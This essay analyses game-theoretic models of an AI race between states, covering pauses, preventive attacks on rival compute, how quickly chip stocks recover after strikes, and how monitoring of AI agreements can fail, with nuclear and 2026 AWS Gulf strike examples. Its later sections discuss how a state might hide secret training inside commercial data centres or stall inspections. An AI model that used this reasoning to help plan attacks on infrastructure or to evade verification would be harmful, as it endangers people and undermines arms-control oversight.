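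Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's odds of winning. Let L be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety of racing (0.85), and B the speed advantage, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. A state will join a pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))L − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)L − 1.

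Take W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead that gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning.

| | Joins a pause if C is above | Pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Both states race if C is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. A pause is harder to secure when the two states are level, because with C between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause and race otherwise.

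The leader pauses so readily because it would probably still win afterwards. A pause in this model only makes the race slower and safer, and one state still eventually gains superintelligence. With W at 1, a laggard that joins a pause has an expected payoff of just 0.12. Roussel and colleagues' model does not let the laggard attack, but a real state in that position might think a war was worth more. The pause reduces the danger of an accident without removing the motive for preventive attack.

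A smaller advantage for the winner would reduce both dangers. If W fell to 0.3, the laggard would join a pause for any C above 0.4 and could expect 0.74 from it. A leader could therefore make both a pause and peace more likely by credibly promising to share the benefits of superintelligence, though this promise would face the same difficulties as any other promise of restraint.

The thresholds also depend on the risk of losing control in a race. If that risk were 5 per cent instead of 15, the laggard would join a pause only if C were above 5.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers and argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are poor evidence of what a government would give up to avoid the risk. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors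 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Other modellers are more cautious. A RAND report finds that incentives will favour faster development until states design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Root, whose basic game ended in mutual sabotage, finds that adding cumulative risks to the game, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

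### What supporters of restraint concede

Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might go to war if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could stop it without starting a general war. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Mazarr allows that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his assessment.

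These concessions concern beliefs as much as facts. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike is infeasible, but Mueller's warning still applies to a government that believes it could carry one out. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so faster and more transparent progress might be safer. Patell and Guest's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since a rival that is unsure whether AGI will be decisive needs less reassurance than one that has just found out that it will be.

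A state that rules out fighting altogether also loses bargaining power. In Fearon's model, A offers B the whole prize this year only because B might otherwise attack. If B would never fight, A would have no reason to concede anything. A state that refrains from preventive attack must therefore still be willing to fight if its rival later demands too much. Mazarr's proposal allows for this, because each side would promise to leave the other's AI projects alone but keep its ability to retaliate.

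## How much delay an attack on research or compute buys

A government considering an attack on a rival's project has to estimate how long the attack would delay the project. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, a war had to delay the rival by at least 23 years to be worthwhile, though a raid with smaller losses could be worthwhile with a shorter delay. Most evidence on what raids achieve comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

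### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The earliest were Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that the Allies believed was the main bottleneck in Germany's programme. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. Bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and when Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies could attack repeatedly because they were already at war with Germany.

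Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor, in a single raid in 1981. Iraq would have had difficulty using the reactor to make a bomb, because France had supplied it for peaceful use and international inspectors monitored it, though it was widely seen as the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. After the raid, Iraq put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped because American planners did not know that they existed or where they were.

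Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, so defenders of the raid can argue that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years. Critics can answer that, without the raid, Iraq might have spent those years on a closely watched reactor instead of a hidden programme. Fuhrmann notes that the raid's effectiveness is still debated. The question is hard to settle because it depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had not attacked.

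Israel's 2007 attack on Syria was a clearer success. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and Israel destroyed it before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have started again.

Fuhrmann argues that Israel had an easier task in both cases because each programme depended on a single facility and neither was about to produce a weapon. In Iran, by contrast, he lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only about a 53 per cent chance of destroying all six.

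Of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the least justification under international law and the least evidence that the programme will succeed.

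The computer worm Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without a war. It disabled only about one in nine of the centrifuges (spinning machines that enrich uranium) at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the total delay range from a few months to about two years. Even two years is short compared with the decades Iran has spent on its programme, but the attackers gave up very little to cause the delay.

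### When states choose to attack

Governments don't pick their targets at random, so past attacks may be a poor guide to what the next one would achieve. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically whether this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict or conflicting foreign policy interests, or when the state with the programme was highly autocratic.

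The results supported all three. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is therefore fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases, and it is often hard to tell whether a government "seriously considered" an attack that never took place.

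Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept substantial risks if they think a particular rival's bomb would be a serious threat. But Fuhrmann writes that fear of a wider war helped stop the United States from bombing nuclear facilities in China and North Korea.

The historical record may understate what a well-chosen attack could do if frightened governments attack even when their chances are poor, but it overstates this if they attack mainly when the target is easy, as Israel did in Syria. The study explains why states attack but not how long the attacks delay a programme, so we cannot tell from it which effect is stronger.

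### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Before the war of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the United States and Israel attacked, the agencies raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. In May 2026, two months into a second war, the estimate had not changed, according to the unnamed sources cited in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. By this estimate, the 2025 attacks added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. A Pentagon spokesman claimed in July 2025 that they had set the programme back by one to two years.

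These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, not how soon it will have one, which is why the estimate could stay the same for almost a year. The extra six months matter only if Iran decides to build one, in which case they give its enemies more time to notice and respond.

The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Ynet, which gives some support to the White House's claim that they "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. But Iran may still have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors can no longer check the stockpile, estimates that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Even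 if the attacks destroyed all of that half, Iran could have enough left for five bombs.

The second war had little effect on the estimate partly because the attackers mostly hit conventional military targets, although Israel also hit some important nuclear sites. The unchanged figure is therefore weak evidence of what a second campaign against the nuclear programme itself could achieve. Experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned in August that Iran might have enough material for up to ten bombs, despite heavy damage to its key sites.

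The attacks also have not brought a settlement closer, as far as American analysts can tell. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an assessment that continued American strikes would probably not make Iran's government more flexible. This matters because a delay is most valuable if the attacker can use it to reach an agreement.

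### Attacking again and again

A rival that keeps its experts and materials can rebuild, so the attacker may have to strike repeatedly. This pattern is called "mowing the grass" in campaigns against armed groups, especially in Gaza. The group builds up its forces, the government attacks once they become too strong, and the group rebuilds. Gibilisco (2023), in *Mowing the grass*, asks why the cycle continues, since a group that expects to lose its weapons has no obvious reason to build them.

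Gibilisco models a government and a terrorist group in a game with no final round. The group decides how much capacity to build, and whatever the government does not destroy carries over into the next round. Cycles of attack occur because each side benefits from keeping the other unsure of its next move. The model does not assume that either side wants revenge, is punishing the other for past behaviour or lacks information about its opponent.

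A much simpler, one-round game with invented payoffs shows why. Suppose that building capacity lowers the group's payoff by 1, and that capacity that survives raises the group's payoff by 2 and lowers the government's by 5. An attack always destroys the capacity but lowers the government's payoff by 2. Both sides choose at the same time. If the group were certain to build, the government would attack. But if the government were certain to attack, the group would not build, and the government would then do better not to attack.

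In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The government attacks half the time, so the group's expected gain from building is 0.5 × 2 = 1, equal to the cost of building. The group builds 40 per cent of the time, so an attack prevents an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2 worth of damage, equal to the cost of attacking.

If the capacity were worth 10 to the group instead of 2, the government would have to attack 90 per cent of the time to make the group hesitate to build. A state that expects AGI to be enormously valuable would keep building unless it expected to lose almost everything it built. Making attacks less burdensome for the government changes the group's behaviour more than the government's. If an attack reduced the government's payoff by only 1 and the other payoffs kept their original values, the government would still attack half the time, but the group would build only 20 per cent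 of the time.

Gibilisco did not write about two states, and a state can do much more than an armed group to hit back or protect what it has. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar objection in *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran*. The Israeli scholars who described the strategy excluded Iran and warned that it might become outdated if armed groups became more like states. CSIS is writing about drones and missiles, which it thinks attackers could never eliminate, so its argument applies less directly to a programme that depends on a few large plants.

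Limited attacks can sometimes replace a war. In Fearon's example, B went to war because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 40 to 55 per cent. If raids could keep it at 40 per cent, A could offer B a settlement worth up to 2.8, compared with 2 from war. Both states could then avoid war as long as the raids reduced B's payoff by less than 0.8 in total, or about 0.08 a year. But A may respond by building where raids cannot reach. B then has to choose between going to war and accepting A's rise, and it may know less about A than before.

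### How quickly compute could recover

How long a loss of capacity lasts depends largely on how fast the programme grows. A programme that loses half its capacity needs about seven years to recover if it keeps growing by 10 per cent a year, but only six months if it keeps doubling every six months. Enrichment capacity grows slowly because plants take years to build, while the stock of AI chips has been growing much faster.

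Suppose that a state's compute doubles every D months and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If growth resumes at the same percentage rate, the old level returns after

D × log₂[1/(1 − f)]

months. This assumes that the state can buy fewer chips because it has fewer already, for example because it pays for new ones with the income from those it is running. If chips instead arrive in the quantities already planned, the old level returns after only

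D × log₂(1 + f)

months. The table is an illustration with D at six months, not an estimate for any real country. Without an attack, the state would have four times its present compute in 12 months.

| Share destroyed | How growth resumes | Back to the old level | Reaches four times the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Same percentage rate | 6 months | 18 months |
| Half | Planned deliveries continue | 3.5 months | 13 months |
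| 90 per cent | Same percentage rate | 20 months | 32 months |
| 90 per cent | Planned deliveries continue | 5.6 months | 13.8 months |

If deliveries continue, even losing every chip would set the state back by only six months, because it expects to receive as many chips in the next six months as it has now. Delaney's premise is that Chinese attacks would delay American AI projects by at least six months. A single attack on installed chips could barely cause that much delay, so his premise requires China to attack repeatedly or to sabotage something else as well.

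The delay also depends on how far the rival is from its goal. If a project needs only the compute it already has, losing half of it delays the project by 3.5 months. If it needs four times as much, the same loss delays it by only one month, because the missing chips are a small part of what will have arrived by then. Early losses of compute may therefore hardly matter, although attacks on nuclear programmes worked best when they came early. But waiting is risky, because once the rival has trained the system and copied it elsewhere, destroying the chips used for training prevents only further training.

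The number of attacks needed to keep the rival's chip stock from exceeding today's level depends on what happens to deliveries. If they continue as planned, the attacker would have to destroy half of the stock six times in the first year and 24 times in the second. If growth were instead proportional to the surviving stock, two such attacks a year would be enough.

An attacker may care more about who is ahead than about its rival's absolute level. Suppose two states have equal compute, but the rival's doubles every six months and the attacker's every nine. Destroying half of the rival's compute puts the attacker ahead by two to one. The rival draws level after 18 months if it grows at its old percentage rate, or after about seven months if deliveries continue as they would have without the attack. Catching up takes longer than recovering its old level in both cases, because the attacker is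 growing too. But if the rival retaliates by destroying half of the attacker's compute, the two are level again at once and the rival pulls ahead.

### What survives and what slows recovery

An attack on data centres does not destroy the algorithms, which researchers know and have stored in many places. It may not destroy the model either. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single disk. An AI developer can keep spare copies wherever it likes, whereas Iran cannot copy its remaining uranium and has to worry about where it is. The attacker can at most reduce how many copies of the model run at once, though that could still be a serious loss if AI systems were doing much of the research.

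Researchers would also survive an attack on empty buildings, and they could keep improving the algorithms. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every 12 months while compute itself doubled every six, the rival's effective compute would double every four months. The rival would then need four months instead of six to recover from losing half its chips. Progress on algorithms would probably slow, though, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

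Governments can also reassign chips. Suppose a country's most important AI project uses a fifth of its compute and an attack destroys half of the total. The government could take enough from commercial users to restore the project in full, leaving businesses to bear the whole loss. It could also rent capacity in foreign data centres, if their owners allowed it. Replacement chips scattered across different sites would help more with running models than with training them, because large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

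Recovery would take longer if chips were scarce. If deliveries stayed at today's monthly rate instead of growing, the state would need 4.3 months to replace half of its stock and 7.8 months to replace 90 per cent. At half that rate, it would need twice as long. A country that depends on foreign suppliers might face such a shortage if war disrupted trade or its suppliers sided with the attacker.

New chips are also useless without buildings and electricity. If they kept arriving but had no power for a year, the project would lose the whole year. Once power returned, however, the stockpiled chips would bring it back to within about a month of its original plan, even if the attack had destroyed half of the old stock. A long interruption can therefore delay a project badly without leaving the rival permanently behind.

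### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 were the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre, according to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Water from the fire-suppression systems also damaged some equipment. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into clusters called availability zones, which are meant to fail independently of one another. The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while the third kept working, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

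AWS's expectations for repairs became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told its customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Power in the UAE would take at least a day to restore |
| 2 March | Recovery would be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Recovery in the UAE would take several months |
| 15 September | It could not restore Bahrain or one of the UAE zones |

Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted at the end of April and that AWS had suspended billing there. In Bahrain, a second zone failed that month and the whole region went offline. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying that the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. AWS plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will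 probably last more than nine months.

Some customers in both countries permanently lost data (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers avoided this by moving to other regions, as AWS had advised after the first strikes. Reuters reports that most of those in Bahrain moved before the region failed. Likewise, an AI laboratory would permanently lose a model only if it had kept every copy in the places that were hit.

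The effect on Amazon as a whole was small. Iran damaged two of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier software failures, which caused problems worldwide. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts the cloud division's second-quarter revenue at $42.2 billion, equivalent to a record annual rate, and Amazon's planned investment for the year at $220 billion. TechRadar claims that the strikes also knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but AP and Reuters mention only civilian disruption, such as at banks.

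The damaged sites have therefore been out of action for much longer than the 3.5 or 5.6 months in the table, while their owner kept growing. This is consistent with the table, which covers a state's total compute. New construction can restore that total even if nobody repairs the old buildings. A state with many large data centres would be in a position more like Amazon's, and one that relied on a single site would be in a position more like Bahrain's.

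The outage is also a poor measure of how long repairs take in peacetime. AWS warned in March that the continuing conflict made conditions unpredictable, and the danger did not end with the April truce. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, though Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody could verify this independently. A company has little reason to rebuild while it expects another attack. The threat of further attacks might also lengthen the delay in a war between AI powers, but only for as long as the attacker is willing to keep fighting.

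Cloud computing is easier to relocate than the training of a large AI model. A bank can move its cloud services to another region if there is room, whereas a training project may need a large part of a site to itself, and that much spare capacity may be hard to find. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. He has a commercial interest in Amazon's expansion, but if he is right, a developer that lost its main site could not simply rent another of the same size.

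The strikes have already affected plans for new sites. Reuters reports that the UAE is revising a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed facilities, underground construction and blast protection. Iraq responded similarly to the loss of Osirak, hiding and dispersing its programme. Such precautions delay construction and make it more expensive, but they would also reduce the damage from the next attack.

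## Whether a rival's progress can be monitored in time

Dispersed and underground sites are harder to monitor as well as harder to bomb. A state needs to learn early enough to act that its rival is close to its goal, if it plans to strike, or has broken an agreement, if it relies on one.

### What monitoring has to measure

Monitoring has to establish how far apart the two states are, how fast each is growing and how long a response would take. The gap and the growth rates determine the rival's catch-up time, which is how long it would take to match the leader if the leader stopped growing. The response window is the time that remains of this when the leader detects the advance.

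Suppose a rival needs 12 months to catch up and its work stays hidden for the first five. The leading state then has seven months to respond. If its government needs two months to agree on what the evidence means and three to prepare a response, it has two months to spare. If the rival could catch up in nine months, the same government would be a month too late.

American officials made a similar division in a 1989 assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons. They distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time (cited in Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

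The gap between leader and follower can be misleading on its own, because the time needed to catch up also depends on compute. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped if the follower has far less compute, but only 4.4 months if the two have equal compute.

### How a pause shortens the response window

Gan examines how long two states could sustain a negotiated pause, such as the one in Plan A, if one of them is ahead. The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (Here δ is not a discount factor.) Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. If a is constant, the follower catches up after

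T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. A follower that was keeping pace before the leader stopped was G/(a + δG) months behind. It takes longer than that to catch up because diffusion fades as the gap closes. For a six-month lag to become a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion has to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

In Gan's full model, compute also grows, even during a pause. It doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because additional chips bring diminishing returns. If both states keep to the pause, the capability gap stays the same. But a secret project that starts later starts with more chips, so it needs less time to catch up.

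Whether this shorter warning ends the agreement depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how much monitoring costs. In Gan's example, keeping to the pause is worth 2.5 to each state, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and the cheating state gets only 1, as in an open race.

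Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at a rate of m findings a month, so the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan measures w from the start of the secret advance and subtracts only the time needed to restart, which is zero in the main example. A state will keep to the pause if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

The chance of discovery therefore has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so monitoring has to be more intensive when the window is shorter.

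Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each state 27m. Each state gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, w must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1? |
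|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After two years, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement viable through month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause, so the leader would restart before a secret advance could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement, by about four months for each month of delay. It fails at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

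A fixed standard for detection can also become too lax. Finding a secret project within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year in, the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month by the time the project was found.

The level of monitoring that deters cheating is also low. It gives a 32 per cent chance of discovery, so about two thirds of secret advances would succeed if anyone attempted them. A government that doubted its rival would make the same calculation about cheating might find that risk unacceptable. Reducing the share that succeed to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, and each state would lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

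These dates are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and uses illustrative values for the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to discover a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrank as compute grew, the agreement could fail at month 12.4 instead.

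The most questionable assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the same example, a leader that ignored a secret advance and waited out all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, doing so in month 39.6. So the shrinking window matters only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

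The threat to resume the race also has to be believable. Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, whereas the AI Futures Project's scenario implies about 80 per cent if the race starts at once. With a risk that high, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

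### Acting on a false alarm

Monitoring in Gan's model never raises a false alarm, but real monitoring does. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a secret AI project. Monitoring raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where there is a project and 10 per cent of cases where there isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a project and 40 of those cause an alarm. The other 950 cause 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

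Detecting more secret projects would make alarms only slightly more reliable. Even if monitoring caught every one, an alarm would be correct only 34 per cent of the time. If monitoring kept its 80 per cent detection rate but cut its false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, an alarm would be correct 81 per cent of the time.

In the earlier comparison of attacks, a cyberattack was worthwhile for China only if it put the danger above 10 per cent, and bombing only if it put the danger above 75 per cent. Even if a secret project were certain to give its owner a decisive advantage, one alarm would justify only the cyberattack. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance of a project to 77 per cent, just enough for bombing. But two reports from the same informant, or from analysts who share a mistaken assumption, are not independent.

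The 5 per cent starting figure also depends on how the rival expects to be treated. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a weak state that decides whether to arm and a strong state that cannot be sure what the weak state has decided. If the strong state's intelligence is good enough, the weak state doesn't arm, because it expects to be attacked if it does. With poorer intelligence, the strong state may attack a rival that was not arming.

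A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this. Building a weapon lowers the weak state's payoff by 1, and completing it adds 3. An attack lowers the weak state's payoff by 2 and destroys any weapon. The strong state loses 1 by attacking and 4 if the weapon is completed. There are no false alarms, and the strong state always attacks if it finds proof.

If the strong state finds proof of a real programme more than 40 per cent of the time, the weak state never builds and there is no war. If it finds proof only 30 per cent of the time, the weak state also risks being attacked without proof. In equilibrium, the weak state then builds about a third of the time, and the strong state attacks a third of the time when it finds no proof. The overall chance of an attack is about 40 per cent, and more than half of the attacks hit a state that wasn't building.

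Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), they argue that the invasion happened because Iraq could not commit to never developing nuclear weapons and the United States could not establish conclusively that Iraq wasn't developing them. In fact Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was not developing any.

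Many people even in Iraq's ruling circle thought Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. He could have reduced the uncertainty by cooperating fully with United Nations inspectors, but Jelnov and his co-authors write that he feared revealing he had none would weaken him at home and in the Arab world and encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He also did not expect ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq.

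Iraq is an imperfect test of the theory, because the United States may have had other reasons to invade. Debs and Monteiro allow for this in their model, where a strong state may also attack to control a weak one's resources.

### Why accurate intelligence can still end in war

Jelnov and his co-authors centre their model on the target's reluctance to accept inspections. A weak state decides whether to build a bomb and, if it has none, whether to prove this by opening its facilities. A strong state has an intelligence system that correctly identifies whether the weak state has a bomb, with a known probability between a half and 1. The strong state most fears leaving a bomb untouched, but would also regret attacking a state that has none. It does not know whether inspections would only mildly embarrass the weak state or damage it so much that its leaders would rather be attacked.

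The strong state is more aggressive when its intelligence is less accurate. Accurate intelligence discourages the weak state from building a bomb, so a report of one is more likely to be a mistake, and the strong state is more hesitant to act on it. In the false-alarm example, if better monitoring reduced the chance of a secret project from 5 to 1 per cent, an alarm would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. Mapping Ignorance's *There may not be weapons of mass destruction. Should we still attack?* explains that a small loss of accuracy can sharply increase the chance of attack.

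Correct intelligence does not always prevent a mistaken war. In one possible outcome of the model, the weak state builds nothing and the strong state's intelligence system correctly reports this, but the weak state refuses inspections and the strong state attacks. The strong state knows that its system is sometimes wrong, and it can't tell from the refusal whether the weak state is building, because leaders with nothing to hide may also refuse.

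*Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a weak state that may want to be attacked because an attack would win it support at home and abroad. This possibility makes a refusal even harder to interpret.

An AI leader may also refuse inspections to protect its training methods, even while keeping to every limit in an agreement. Inspectors who learned those methods could speed up diffusion to its rival. In Gan's example, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. Accepting inspections might not prove much about the leader's compliance, since inspectors who visit one site learn little about the others.

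The 2017 model assumes that the weak state cannot influence what the strong state's intelligence detects. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) drops this assumption and gives the weak state technology that can disrupt the intelligence signal. AI developers may be able to do the same, for example by spreading secret work across data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

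### When a rival plays for time

A state can also hide its growth behind slow negotiations. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, asks why states tolerate delay in some crises and attack in others. In his model, one state is either rising or static. A rising state gains power if the talks drag on, while a static one wants a quick settlement but may face delays it can't control. The other state sees the delay but not its cause, and must decide whether to wait or fight.

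A large expected power shift would lead to war at least some of the time if the opponent could tell that a delay was deliberate. Uncertainty about the cause can prevent war, because the opponent does not want to fight a damaging war over a delay that was due to a missed train or an illness. A rising state may therefore complete its rise in peace. But repeated delays make innocent explanations less plausible.

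To illustrate, suppose that there is at first a 10 per cent chance that a state is rising. A rising state always delays, and a static one has an even chance of being held up in any round. After n delays in a row, the chance that the state is rising is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ).

The opponent's estimate of the probability of a power shift is 18 per cent after one delay, 31 per cent after two, 47 per cent after three and 64 per cent after four. If the opponent attacks once it thinks a power shift is more likely than not, it will tolerate three delays and attack after the fourth.

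Dong sees this pattern in the talks between Russia and Japan that began in August 1903. Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays. Japan accepted these explanations at first, but came to believe that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region, and went to war in 1904.

In 1915, China deceived Japan in negotiations over twenty-one Japanese demands that would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government. China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, stalled by pleading poor health and the need to consult his president, and by having his staff serve tea and cigarettes at three-hour meetings. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats secretly sought foreign support. Japan did not suspect this and kept negotiating, and by May it had to reduce its demands.

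Two cases cannot show how often delay works, and in 1915 China was gaining diplomatic support rather than building up its army. But a government that wanted to delay an AI inspection would have many credible excuses, such as security clearances, trade secrets or unfinished buildings. Any time its rival spent waiting would leave less time to respond.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their power capacity from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. That capacity limits the number of chips a site can run. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 500-megawatt site can run about 250,000. Construction also takes long enough to give observers some warning of new capacity.

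But an observer cannot tell from power use what the chips are doing. A company can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or study safety, and a pause would prohibit only the training. A threatening project could also be small. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. If the leader's chips used 10 gigawatts, an equally efficient project of that size would need 170 megawatts and could fit inside one large commercial site. Most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which does not require a new building.

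Satellite and power data are therefore better evidence of how much a rival could do than of whether it has broken a promise. They would be more useful for enforcing a limit on total computing capacity than for enforcing a ban on particular kinds of training.

Testing a rival's models measures capability more directly, but outsiders can usually test only what a company has released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months outsiders testing its released models would have underestimated its capabilities. Test scores can also jump from one model to the next, so it is risky to estimate an unreleased model's capabilities by extending the trend from earlier models.

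*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how a lag of this kind affects restraint. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid the risk by developing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, but each would earn more if it got ahead of the other.

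If new models stay hidden for L months and a rival works at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L months of full-speed work before the rival can react. If g is one half and L is seven months, the lead is three and a half months. If the rival then switches to full speed too, both firms advance equally fast, so the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

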